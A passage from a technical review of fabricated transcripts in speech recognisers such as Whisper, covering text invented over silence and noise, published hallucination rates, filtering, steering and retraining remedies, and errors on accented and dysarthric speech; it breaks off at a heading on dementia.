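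Whisper writes words less often over near-silence than over music or noise. If only the prior mattered, the three rates would be about equal, because none of these recordings carries information about what someone said. Whisper has probably learned, to some extent, to treat silence as evidence for an empty transcript. It has probably learned this less well for music, which online videos often caption with lyrics. Some of the music clips may also contain singing, so a few of the "fabrications" could be real words.

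The fabricated text mostly fits the prediction that output collapses onto stock phrases. In *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025), large-v3 transcribed 55.2% of the clips in UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short recordings of city noise, as the single word "so". But the sound sometimes shapes the text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala cite "dog, dog, dog, dog" for barking and "the train is coming up" for a car horn. These outputs do not come from the prior alone. They resemble captions that describe a sound, and Whisper may well have been trained on such captions.

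Wang and colleagues also ran a Conformer-CTC recogniser on the same city noise. It returned text for 13.5% of the clips, against 99.97% for Whisper. This type of model labels each short slice of sound with a piece of text or a blank, and ignores the text it has already produced. It therefore has almost no language prior, which probably helps a great deal, though the two models also differ in training data. Google's Chirp 2 also invents speech. The GDELT Project's *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models* describes television news broadcasts in which it frequently did so over musical interludes that the original Chirp had correctly ignored.

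OpenAI will shut down whisper-1, its hosted version of Whisper, and several later models on February 26, 2027, according to its *speech to text* guide. OpenAI's developers claimed that one of those later models hallucinated 89% less than whisper-1, as The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* reports. But anyone can still run the published version of Whisper, and Zolkepli puts downloads of its large-v3 version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at roughly 4.6 million a month.

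### Why published rates disagree

Three papers report hallucination rates of 99.97%, 95.98% and 76.08% for Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K. The model and the clips are the same, so the differences must come from how the researchers ran the model and what they counted.

Whisper has a built-in filter for segments without speech. It uses the probability of a special "no speech" marker, which the model learned to output for segments with no voice, and the average log-probability of the text it produced, a measure of confidence. Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability alone was not enough to identify empty segments, so they combined the two measures. A segment counts as silence only if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for each piece of text.

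The requirement for low confidence lets many fabrications through. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that Whisper often produces them with high confidence. High confidence is to be expected for stock phrases with a high prior.

The highest of the three rates, 99.97%, comes from Wang and colleagues, who counted every non-empty output. Aparin and colleagues counted only clips that passed the filter, with both conditions applied, and got 95.98%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe a stricter filter, which discards a segment whenever the marker's probability exceeds 0.6, however confident the model is. With this filter, the rate was 76.08%. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the average rate over three sound collections rose from 46% to 72%, with no change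 to the model.

One of their figures may be wrong. They report a rate of 21.35% for large-v3 on FSD50K, another of the three collections, whereas Aparin and colleagues found 73.6% on their own voice-free selection from it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also give 21.35%, but for the much smaller model Whisper small.

Counting clips also ignores how much text the model invents for each one. In *Less is More*, Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024) counted characters instead, and found that large-v3 invented 114.8 per minute over 48 hours of music and noise. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that wrote "so" for every four-second clip would have a hallucination rate of 100% but invent only 30 characters per minute. One that wrote a 60-character sentence for every tenth clip would have a rate of 10% but invent 90 characters per minute.

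### What speech collections leave out

Tests on standard speech collections can make Whisper's fabrication look rare. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections and looked for two signs of failure that need no human judge: text repeated at least six times in a row, and words written where a voice activity detector found no speech. These signs appeared in 54.7% of AudioSet clips, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube audio, and in one of the 8,000 clips from a collection of clean speech.

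GigaSpeech and AudioSet both contain YouTube recordings, but GigaSpeech includes only the stretches where someone is talking. This excludes almost every clip on which a model could write words over silence. Since large-v3 writes words over nearly all voice-free sound, the 54.7% is probably close to the share of AudioSet clips in which no voice was detected. It does not mean that Whisper fails on half of all YouTube audio.

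Zolkepli used clips found in this way to build a "wild" test that includes 4,421 real recordings without speech. Large-v3 wrote words over practically all of them, partly because these clips were included only if large-v3 had already done so. This selection can also make a remedy look more effective than it is, because almost any change to the model will make it fail on slightly fewer of the clips it failed on before. The results from two related models, large-v2 and turbo (which has four decoder layers instead of 32), are more informative. Both also wrote words over every one of these clips, although neither was used to find them.

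### Filters around the model

The most direct remedy is to remove stretches without speech before the recogniser receives them. *WhisperX* (Bain, Huh and colleagues, 2023) does this with a voice activity detector, which scores each moment of the recording for the presence of a voice. The system keeps the high-scoring stretches and cuts any longer than 30 seconds at the point where the score is lowest. It then joins short neighbouring stretches into chunks of up to 30 seconds, the length used in Whisper's training. Whisper transcribes each chunk without the text of the previous one, because Bain and colleagues found that earlier text encouraged hallucination and repetition.

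This reduced insertions from 7.7% to 6.7% on long recordings of talks and from 3.2% to 2.2% on a set of YouTube videos. These gains are modest, but people speak through most of these recordings. The effect is much larger on recordings without speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that WhisperX's detector cut large-v3's average hallucination rate from 47.2% to 5.2% over their three sound collections. The detector rejected no utterances from LibriSpeech, a standard test made from English audiobooks, and the word error rate on the clearer half of that test fell from 4.07% to 2.67%.

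How well this works depends on the detector. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for the widely used Silero detector on a collection of environmental sounds, so it could pass nearly two fifths of such clips to the recogniser. Audiobooks are also an easy test of whether a detector misses speech, because narrators speak clearly and steadily. A detector that catches all of their speech could still miss a faint voice or someone who speaks in short bursts.

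Whisper's own filter requires no extra computation, but tuning it helps large-v3 very little. Lowering the marker's threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced the average rate by about one percentage point. Whisper medium, a smaller version, benefited more. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 cut its rate from 29.5% to 13.1%, but the filter also rejected more real speech, 0.80% instead of 0.14%. The filter may also be missing altogether, since Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models, offers neither of its thresholds.

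A blocklist deletes phrases that a model is known to invent from its finished transcript. Barański and colleagues proposed this method and published a curated list of 294 phrases. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested their own list of only 11 phrases, which barely lowered the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K, from 76.1% to 75.4%. Their list did not contain "so", the word that Wang and colleagues found in more than half of the outputs on those clips. The small drop is therefore weak evidence against blocklists in general.

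A longer blocklist catches more fabrications, but it cannot distinguish an invented "thank you" from a real one. Zolkepli merged four public lists into a lexicon of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On the voice-free wild clips, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase in the lexicon. About a fifth of outputs also matched on clips with speech from the same source, and deleting those could remove words people really said. A blocklist is therefore safest after another method has established that the clip contains no speech. Most of the lexicon is also of little use for recognising future fabrications, since about 90% of the entries had appeared only once.

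### Changing the model's internal signals

Filters leave the recogniser as it is. Three of the papers instead change what happens inside it.

Each layer of the decoder in large-v3 has 20 attention heads, the components through which each step draws on the text written so far. Wang and colleagues numbered the heads in each layer, switched off those sharing a number across all layers, one number at a time, and measured how much the model fabricated when given city noise. Heads 1, 6 and 11 mattered most, and switching off all three removed about three quarters of the fabrications. To preserve accuracy, they then switched these heads back on and retrained only them, in every layer, on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts as the targets.

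They describe this as tuning three heads, but three in each of 32 layers makes 96 out of 640. Head numbers don't correspond across layers, so the experiment does not show that three particular components cause hallucination. They also chose the heads using the same city recordings on which they measured the improvement, so the hallucination rate on other sounds could be higher.

Aparin and colleagues left the weights alone and changed the encoder's output, a method known as activation steering. They averaged the encoder's internal signals over noise clips that led to hallucinations, did the same for clips that did not, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $v$. While the model runs, they add a multiple of this direction to its signals:

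$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

This barely helped large-v3. A second version first passes the signals through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts 1,280 numbers into 10,240 features, of which only 50 are active at a time. The researchers shifted only the ten features that best predicted hallucination. This worked much better in English, but when they applied it to two layers, the character error rate on a standard test of Chinese rose from 9.3% to 59.9%. They suggest this happened because the autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech.

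Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala intervened later, in the decoder. They too compared noise clips that produced text with noise clips that did not, and found the four directions in which the decoder's signals differed most. They call the space that these directions span a "hallucination space", and subtract the part of each signal that lies in it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

The rows of $B$ are the four directions, and with $\alpha = 1$ the subtraction is complete. A "gated" version first runs Whisper normally and makes the change only if the no-speech marker has a probability of at least 5%.

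The next table shows each method's results for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K and its word error rate on clear audiobook speech. The papers ran and scored the model differently, so their starting points differ and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Hallucination rate before | After | Word error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads per layer switched off | 99.97% | 24.1% | 2.12% | 3.57% |
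| Three heads per layer retrained | 99.97% | 15.5% | 2.12% | 2.19% |
| Direct steering | 95.98% | 90.2% | 2.11% | 4.11% |
| Sparse steering, last layer | 95.98% | 30.7% | 2.11% | 2.38% |
| Sparse steering, two layers | 95.98% | 19.9% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
| Projection, always on | 76.08% | 0.9% | 4.06% | 12.95% |
| Projection, gated | 76.08% | 2.7% | 4.06% | 6.17% |

Projection gives the lowest hallucination rates but reduces accuracy the most. It works largely by making the no-speech marker more likely, so that Whisper's filter discards the segment. The always-on version also made the filter discard 10.5% of clear audiobook utterances, and the gated version 2.9%. The "hallucination space" the researchers describe may therefore partly separate speech from everything else. In their comparison, the gated version had an average hallucination rate of 4.1% over three collections. The ordinary voice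 activity detector had a rate of 5.2% but discarded no speech, so it is the better choice for most purposes.

In the steering work, a simple classifier could use the encoder's signals to predict whether a noise clip would lead to a hallucination. Given one clip that did and one that did not, it rated the first as the more likely to do so about 80% of the time. So the decoder often receives usable signs that a hallucination is likely, but writes text anyway.

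### Quiet models and mute models

Wang and colleagues also retrained the entire decoder on noise with empty targets. The hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on audiobooks rose to 100%, the same as if the model had output nothing.

A model can reduce its loss on such examples by learning that noise is evidence for an empty transcript, or by raising the prior probability of an empty transcript for every recording. Suppose training makes the empty transcript 100 times as likely as "thank you" before the model takes the sound into account. A clear recording that favours "thank you" by 10,000 to 1 would still be transcribed correctly, but a faint one that favours it by only 20 to 1 would produce an empty transcript. If every training example has an empty target, training does not penalise this mistake. Kang, Wallace and colleagues saw a similar effect when they assigned "I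 don't know" targets at random in their trivia experiment.

Adding non-speech audio to a large speech training set is safer. For Canary, NVIDIA's speech recogniser, Puvvada and colleagues added 300 hours of non-speech audio to tens of thousands of hours of speech. Fabricated text fell from 95.6 to 70.8 characters per minute, and the model was still more accurate than Whisper on most of their tests. For the next version, described in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) used 36,000 hours of non-speech audio, about 2% of the training data, and paired it with empty transcripts.

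Developers often train new speech recognisers on transcripts that Whisper generated, after filtering out the hallucinated ones. Zolkepli argues that this "deletes the evidence" of the fault, because the new model is never trained on clips that should have an empty transcript. But filtering need not deprive a model of these examples. Sekoyan and colleagues took their 36,000 hours of non-speech audio from the material their own filter had rejected, and trained their model on it with the correct, empty transcripts.

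Zolkepli's main example of muteness is a version of Whisper turbo that the company Mesolitica retrained for Malaysian speech, with non-speech clips in the mixture. It outputs words for 16.7% of silent clips, 31.0% of music clips and 9.3% of clips of other sounds, far less often than any of OpenAI's own versions. To test whether the retrained model also missed real speech, Zolkepli played each model recordings of people saying the stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching". The retrained model recovered 41.1% of them, against 69.8% for large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated several times.

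The model's specialisation in Malaysian speech could also explain the poor recovery, because the spoken phrases are in 83 languages. On FLEURS, a collection of read sentences in many languages, its character error rate for a typical language was 1.26, compared with 0.08 for the turbo model it started from. A rate above 1 means the model is writing a lot of wrong text, which a mute model would not do. The missing repeated phrases are better evidence of muteness than the 41.1%.

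### Teaching the phrases along with the silence

Zolkepli's remedy is to train the model on noise clips with an empty target and on clips where somebody really says a stock phrase, with that phrase as the target. If the model only raised its prior for the empty transcript, it would do worse on the spoken phrases. To get both kinds of clip right, it has to use the audio to tell them apart.

Nobody had a collection of people saying these phrases, so Zolkepli generated recordings with text-to-speech programs. The recordings cover only phrases that appeared at least twice in the lexicon, since most of the others were long fragments that no program could pronounce sensibly. Zolkepli then ran a speech recogniser on each recording and kept those from which it could recover the phrase. This left 22,845 recordings for training and 6,267 for testing.

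Zolkepli retrained large-v3 in 33 configurations, varying how many weights were adjusted, which ones, and how fast. Each configuration was run twice, once with the synthetic phrases and once without. Both versions of the training mixture contained Malay speech, clips of repeated words, and noise and music with empty targets.

Adding the phrases made the model output words for fewer of the voice-free wild clips in 31 of the 33 pairs. The median reduction was about 12 percentage points. Recovery of spoken phrases improved in 32 pairs, by a median of about 19 points. The first result is more surprising, because adding the phrases left fewer training clips with empty targets. All runs used 16,000 training clips, and the share with empty targets was 77% without the phrases but only 47% with them.

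Almost every model trained without the synthetic phrases reached a lower training loss than its counterpart, because an empty transcript is easy to predict. A developer who chose between the two mixtures by training loss would have picked the worse one.

The model that Zolkepli considers best compares with the original as follows:

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Best retrained model |
|---|---|---|
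| Words over silence | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Words over wild clips without speech | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken stock phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, clear English | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 0.305 | 0.398 |

The first row is based on only 42 clips, which Zolkepli generated from six noise levels at seven lengths. The rate fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, or from 26 clips to one. That drop is too large to be chance, but the test is too small to distinguish 2.4% from, say, 7%. It also covers only one very simple kind of background. On real recordings without speech, the same model still writes words nearly half the time.

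It is slightly odd that this model did best, because it comes from one of the two pairs in which adding the phrases made the model write words over more of the wild clips. Its twin, trained without the phrases, wrote words over only 15% of those clips, but it also recovered just 51% of spoken phrases, so it probably tended to write nothing even when there was speech. Both models also exceed the 4% limit on English word error that Zolkepli sets for a model worth releasing. Among the models within that limit that were trained with the phrases, the lowest share of wild clips given words is 61%.

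The improvement in recovery is also hard to interpret. The test recordings use the same kinds of synthetic voice as the training recordings, so the model may partly have learned to understand those voices, and it became slightly worse on real speech. Without the synthetic phrases, the only speech in the training mixture was Malay and repeated words. The phrases added thousands of clips in 83 languages, which alone might have stopped the model from forgetting those languages. English accuracy hardly changed in most of the runs without the phrases, which suggests that the model was forgetting other languages more than it was going mute. Training on a third mixture, with the stock phrases replaced by the same number of ordinary sentences, would show whether the phrases themselves matter.

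The experiment also complicates the idea that a few attention heads are to blame. When Zolkepli adjusted only the attention components, models trained with the phrases still output words for at least 76% of the wild clips. Also adjusting the feed-forward layers (the parts that process each position separately) made this less frequent in all 15 comparisons. This advantage disappeared when the training mixture lacked the phrases. Wang and colleagues got a large reduction by changing attention heads alone, and Aparin and colleagues got one without changing the decoder, so the fault probably has no single location in the network.

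The most serious drawback is worse transcription in other languages. All of the retrained models did worse than the original on FLEURS, where even the best one had an average error of 0.398 across 58 languages, compared with 0.305 for the original. Tests in English alone would have revealed little of this, because most of the models stayed within a few tenths of a point of the original's word error rate on audiobooks. Each model trained for only 1,000 steps, less than a third of one pass through the full mixture, and Zolkepli leaves open whether longer training would repair the damage.

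## Accented, disordered and rarely recorded speech

Unlike silence, an accented or slurred recording usually contains all the words, but in a form that was rare in the recogniser's training data.

Few studies count fabrications, so it is hard to tell whether a recogniser invents text for such speech or only mishears it. Most report only the word error rate. Some report the insertion rate, which is the number of inserted words divided by the number spoken. Inserted words include fabrications, but also repetition loops, stray function words and mishearings that use more words than the original.

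### Nine recognisers and a fairness ratio

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine speech recognisers that depend on language models to different degrees. Wav2Vec2 has no language model and turns each slice of sound directly into characters. Three sizes of Whisper learned an implicit language model from their training transcripts. The other five (two versions of Qwen3-ASR, two of Granite-Speech, and Canary-Qwen) pass the sound to a large language model already trained on text alone.

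The researchers ran all nine on about 43,000 recordings of people reading English aloud. Roughly 16,400 came from Common Voice, a collection recorded by volunteers, some of whom state their accent. The rest came from Fair-Speech, in which Americans of different ethnicities read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain differences in error.

Their measure of fairness is the highest word error rate of any group divided by the lowest:

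$$R = \frac{\max_g \text{WER}_g}{\min_g \text{WER}_g}$$

A ratio of 1 means that every group has the same error rate, whether low or high. Wav2Vec2 has the lowest ethnic ratio of the nine models, 1.58, with error rates of 26.3% for White speakers and 41.6% for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has a ratio of 3.03, but its rates are 2.8% and 8.5%, so it is far more accurate for every group. Ginjala and colleagues call the Wav2Vec2 result "low-accuracy parity" and recommend publishing each group's error rate along with the ratio. The ratio also becomes erratic when the lowest rate is close to zero. When speakers were grouped by first language, Whisper small had a ratio of 15, because its error rate was 1.0% for Filipino speakers and 14.3% for French speakers.

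Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models. The error-rate ratios ranged from 3.13 to 4.04 for Whisper and from 2.28 to 3.68 for the models that include a large language model, so the researchers conclude that these models do not amplify racial bias.

That conclusion depends on the comparison group. The ratio compares Black speakers with the best-performing group, which for Whisper was Asian speakers. The last column of this table compares Black speakers with White speakers instead.

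| Model | White | Black | Lowest group | Highest ÷ lowest | Black ÷ White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 26.3% | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 3.13 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen | 4.9% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 3.47 | 2.38 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 5.3% | 2.28 | 1.60 |

By this comparison, all five models that include a large language model have a wider gap between Black and White speakers than Whisper large-v3 does. Most of the widening comes from better recognition of White speakers, but four of the five also make more errors on Black speakers than large-v3 does. A safer claim is that the spread across all ethnic groups did not grow.

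Fabrication probably accounts for little of this gap. Large-v3 inserted words at a rate of 1.25% for Black speakers and 0.64% for White speakers, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B at 1.05% and 0.65%. The two Granite models inserted more words for White speakers. Most of the errors are therefore words the models got wrong or left out.

### Whisper on Indian-accented English

Whisper large-v3 seems to handle Indian accents worse than smaller Whisper models do. On 511 Common Voice recordings of Indian-accented speech, the insertion rate was 3.22% for Whisper small, 1.53% for medium and 9.62% for large-v3. The tested models that include a large language model stayed below 3.1% on the same recordings, and large-v3 itself had a rate of only 0.96% on US accents. Ginjala and colleagues call this an accent-specific hallucination problem.

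Little of the added text is invented content. Of the 495 words Whisper large-v3 inserted, 43% were classified as repetition loops, 48% as function words such as "the" and "of", and only 9.3% (46 words) as content. Whisper medium inserted 49 content words and Whisper small 101, so by this count the largest model invented no more than the others.

Even some of the content words are mishearings rather than fabrications, such as the published example "kim ming mc-donnell" for "Kimberley Macdonald". Another example, "go and see what happens" for "grow sea monkeys", begins with similar sounds but turns into a more common phrase. The researchers say that for most of the other models, these insertions are mainly phonetic mismatches that the scoring program counted as added words.

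The jump to 9.62% may come almost entirely from one recording. To estimate uncertainty, Ginjala and colleagues repeatedly drew 511 recordings at random from the original 511, so a recording could appear several times or not at all. The 95% interval for large-v3's word error rate runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, whereas medium's runs from 11.8% to 14.6%. An interval as wide and lopsided as large-v3's is typical when one recording accounts for a large share of the errors.

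In a likely candidate from the paper, large-v3 transcribed a sentence about an officer named Boyd as a repeating "the 1st day of the 1st day of". The researchers let Whisper write up to 440 tokens per recording, and a common word is usually one token. A loop that ran to the limit would add over 400 words, about half of them "the" and "of". This fits the breakdown, which has nearly equal numbers of loop words and function words.

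If that is what happened, large-v3's insertion rate on the other 510 recordings is about 1.4% and its word error rate is around 10.6%, both better than medium's. The evidence that the problem is specific to Indian accents would also be weak. Indian-accented recordings make up 22% of the accent comparison, so a single loop occurring at random would fall among them about one time in five.

A few loops can distort other averages just as badly. Zolkepli found that Mesolitica's Malaysian version of Whisper turbo had a word error rate of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech. After he removed the roughly 1% of clips with a long repetition, the rate fell to 33.9%.

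### Damaging the recordings

Ginjala and colleagues also damaged the audio in 12 ways. They used three levels each of background noise, echo, inserted silence, and masking, which replaces parts of the sound with zeros. For each condition they divided the fairness ratio after the damage by the ratio before it:

$$\alpha = \frac{R_{\text{damaged}}}{R_{\text{clean}}}$$

An $\alpha$ above 1 means the damage widened the gap between groups. Masking 30% of the audio narrowed the ethnic gap in every model, with $\alpha$ between 0.36 and 0.79. This is again parity at low accuracy, since the error rate rose to 58.9% for Wav2Vec2 and to 33.9% even for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most robust of the nine models.

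Silence had less regular effects. Inserting a silence a quarter as long as the recording, at a random point, widened Whisper small's accent gap by a factor of 4.64. The error rate for African accents roughly quadrupled, while the rate for Canadian accents hardly changed. With longer silences, the gap returned almost to its original size. The researchers suggest that shorter silences set off hallucination loops for particular accents.

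However, only 51 recordings had African accents, and they contained about 520 words in total. The rise is roughly 340 additional errors, fewer than one full-length loop would produce. A loop that appears in a single recording at one length of silence and disappears at the next would also explain why the effect doesn't grow as the silence gets longer.

With inserted silence at 75%, Whisper large-v3's error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% on Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% on English accents (those of speakers from England). Ginjala and colleagues conclude that damage redistributes bias between groups. The changes could also have a more mundane explanation, in which the one loop among the Indian recordings stopped and about two new ones started among the 381 English recordings. Counting the recordings with loops in each group would show whether this happened.

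Noise had a more plausible link to accent. With moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% on Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% on US accents. These are the two largest groups, so a few odd recordings are less likely to explain the result. The published $\alpha$ of 1.63 still exaggerates the change, partly because the model happened to make about seven fewer errors on the 99 Canadian recordings with the noise than without it.

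In all of these recordings, people read prepared sentences. Many of the Common Voice sentences come from Wikipedia, which large language models are routinely trained on. A prior learned from written text is less suited to spontaneous speech, which contains hesitations and unfinished sentences.

### Does a stronger language model fabricate more?

On Indian accents, recognisers with a large language model mostly fabricated less than Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, even though they might be expected to have the strongest prior. Four of the five had insertion rates between 0.7% and 1.1%, compared with 1.8% for Wav2Vec2. The fifth, Granite-Speech-8B, reached 3.07%, but 70% of its insertions were loops.

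Masking provides a better test, because it removes information while the speakers, sentences and models stay the same. With 30% of the Fair-Speech audio masked, Whisper small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. Large-v3 inserted 10,365, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted only 1,353, 3% of them in loops. The researchers let Whisper generate up to 440 tokens per recording but limited models with a large language model, such as Qwen, to 256, which makes Whisper's loops longer. Without the loops, large-v3 still inserted about five times as many words as Qwen. Qwen's error rate of 33.9% is close to what it would get by omitting the words in the masked 30%, though the paper doesn't report how many it omitted.

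This doesn't refute the Bayesian account, in which the output depends on the strength of the prior relative to the evidence. Qwen3-ASR also makes fewer errors than Whisper on ordinary speech, so it probably extracts more evidence from the same sound, and that extra evidence can outweigh a stronger prior. Loops also suggest a poor language model more than a powerful one, because a good model of English should give a very low probability to a tenth consecutive "the first day of".

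Insertion counts could also make these models look more accurate than they are, because a strong prior can substitute other words without making the sentence longer. The results show that a larger language model does not necessarily insert more text, but they don't show how often it replaces the speaker's words.

Ginjala and colleagues argue that the main cause is audio compression, or how much a system condenses the sound before passing it to the language model. Among models of about two billion parameters, the accent ratio was 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR, which compresses little, 2.00 for Canary-Qwen, which compresses more, and 3.30 for Granite-Speech, which passes the sound through a narrow bottleneck. The share of loops under masking rose in the same order, from 3% to 30% to about half. A bottleneck would plausibly discard the fine phonetic detail needed to recognise speech in an unfamiliar accent.

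Comparing these three models can't establish this, though, because they also differ in their training data and language models. The smaller Qwen3-ASR compresses as little as the larger one, yet its accent ratio is 2.72, worse than Canary-Qwen's. Granite's accent ratio is high in large part because it did so well on the 99 Canadian recordings, where it made about 14 fewer errors than Qwen. For ethnicity, Granite has the lower ratio. The evidence on loops is stronger than on fairness, but Whisper loops without any such bottleneck, so compression can be at most one cause of looping.

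### Losing the sound without inventing a sentence

Sayed and colleagues disabled the last encoder block in two recognisers and found no fluent fabrications. The type of error depended on the decoder. The recogniser that does not use its own earlier text produced garble in 87% of cases, such as "deonateed air li he gter", while the one that uses it produced loops in 98%.

They conclude that a loss of grounding is necessary but not sufficient for fluent fabrication. They did not test Whisper or a recogniser with a large language model, the designs most likely to behave differently.

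Their work also shows that automatic rules can badly overcount hallucinations. The rules flagged transcripts that shared no four-word sequence with the correct text or were much too long. A language model then classified all 301 flagged transcripts from undamaged models, and only nine as fluent fabrications. In one of the nine, birds that "still look like a dinosaur" became someone who looked "like a diamond sword". Most of the others were short sentences in which an ordinary error, such as "pay tribute" for "paid tribute", was enough to break every four-word match.

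When people with six different native languages read English sentences, the first recogniser's word error rate ranged from 2.4% for Hindi speakers to 18.1% for Vietnamese speakers. Speakers from India were the easiest to transcribe here, although they were among the hardest for every model in the Common Voice test. There were only about four speakers per language, so the choice of individuals may explain some of this contrast. The contrast also suggests that difficulty depends on what a particular model learned from rather than on the accent itself.

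### Distance from the training data

Speech can differ from training data in ways other than accent. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* tests 20 speech recognisers on recordings from settings including courtrooms, clinics, meetings, air traffic control and homes. Its authors measured each collection's distance from audiobook speech by comparing a model's average internal signals on the two, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each transcript contained a hallucination. The correlation between this distance and the increase in hallucinated transcripts was 0.91.

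Word error rate rose with distance almost as closely, so much of this correlation may reflect transcription getting harder overall. Comparing cases with similar word error rates is more informative. Whisper large-v3 got 19.2% of words wrong in medical consultations and 18.8% in Supreme Court recordings, but the judge found hallucinations in 4.5% of the medical transcripts and 15.4% of the court transcripts. On conversational speech, Wav2Vec2 had a word error rate of 43.4% and hallucinated in 6.2% of transcripts, while Qwen2-Audio, which is built on a large language model, had a word error rate of 47.4% and hallucinated in 32.1%. This second comparison is consistent with a stronger prior turning misrecognition into fluent invention, but it conflicts with the insertion results for the newer Qwen3-ASR.

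In GLOBE, a collection of English speech in many accents, the judge found hallucinations in 50.6% of transcripts from the smallest Whisper model and 3.1% of those from Whisper medium. Both models learned from the same data, so Whisper medium probably hallucinates less because it extracts more from accented speech.

These percentages are higher than a strict definition of fabrication would give. The scheme counts serious changes of meaning as hallucinations, and under adversarial noise (sound designed to fool recognisers) it classified every HuBERT transcript as hallucinated. HuBERT has no decoder that builds on earlier text, so its output was probably not all fluent. The judge agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 71% of the time.

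### Dysarthria

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which damage or disease of the nervous system weakens control of the muscles used for speaking. The speaker knows the words, but they come out slurred, slow or imprecise. Dysarthric speech therefore shows the effect of atypical sound more clearly than aphasic speech, in which the choice of words is often unusual too.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial systems on 732 utterances from TORGO, a public collection of dysarthric speech. In mild cases, the leading systems got 1% to 2% of words wrong. Across all eight systems, error rates ranged from 18% to 32% in moderate cases and from 52% to 69% in severe cases. General-purpose models that accept audio, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than dedicated recognisers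 in severe cases. The tests date from September 2025, so current models may do better.

Unlike most work on dysarthria, this paper counts one kind of fabrication, fluent output in the wrong language. GPT-4o produced it for 38 of the 284 severely dysarthric utterances (13%) and GPT-4o Mini for 54 (19%), but neither Gemini model did so more than twice. GPT-4o transcribed "Usually minus several buttons" as "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks roughly like Welsh. In a different kind of error, Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence.

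An instruction to transcribe the English speech verbatim reduced the wrong-language outputs to 11 or fewer and GPT-4o's word error rate from 60% to 53%. The longest version of the instruction also told the model not to guess at unclear words. Removing that sentence made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the rest of the prompt, most likely from naming the language. Naming English makes Welsh output less likely but gives the model no more information about which words were spoken, which may be why the word error rate stayed above 50%.

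Counting fabrications by the language of the output misses those in English. GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost", a fluent sentence with a different meaning and no added words. Substitutions made up 58% to 74% of errors in severe cases, depending on the system, and nobody has sorted them into mishearings and inventions. Only four speakers were severe cases, and their average error rates ranged from 49% to 78%.

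Two other studies suggest that recordings like these contain much more information than recognisers extract. In *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion of Dysarthric to Healthy Speech for ASR*, El Hajal, Hermann and colleagues (2025) changed the timing of TORGO recordings without changing the words. Their program divided the sound into vowel-like stretches, harsher consonants and silences, then stretched or shortened each to match the rhythm of an audiobook narrator. This lowered Whisper's error rate, most of all in the severe cases, although it remained high. Also changing the voice brought no noticeable further improvement. They attribute Whisper's errors on severe speech largely to hallucination, but they give no count and only one example, a transcript that repeats "I just" until it ends. Because the method also shortens pauses, it can't separate the effect of slow speech from that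 of silence.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) used 11,218 recordings from 437 people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Further training cut the word error rate of Voxtral-Small, a speech model with 24 billion parameters, from 13.9% to 6.7%. None of the test speakers were in the additional training data, so the model had learned something general about such speech.

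Telling the untrained models about the speaker's diagnosis and symptoms did not help, and a description of the wrong person worked no worse than the right one. These prompts increased insertions in Voxtral-Small and one of the Gemma models. Without any instruction, Audio Flamingo 3 often described or commented on the recording instead of transcribing it, which produced an error rate of 49.5%, compared with about 16% with a structured prompt.

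This team, like Alsayegh and Masood, capped each recording's error rate at 100% before averaging. The cap keeps one repetition loop from dominating the average, but it also gives a transcript with a thousand invented words the same score as an empty one, so the averages don't measure fabrication well.

### Dementia

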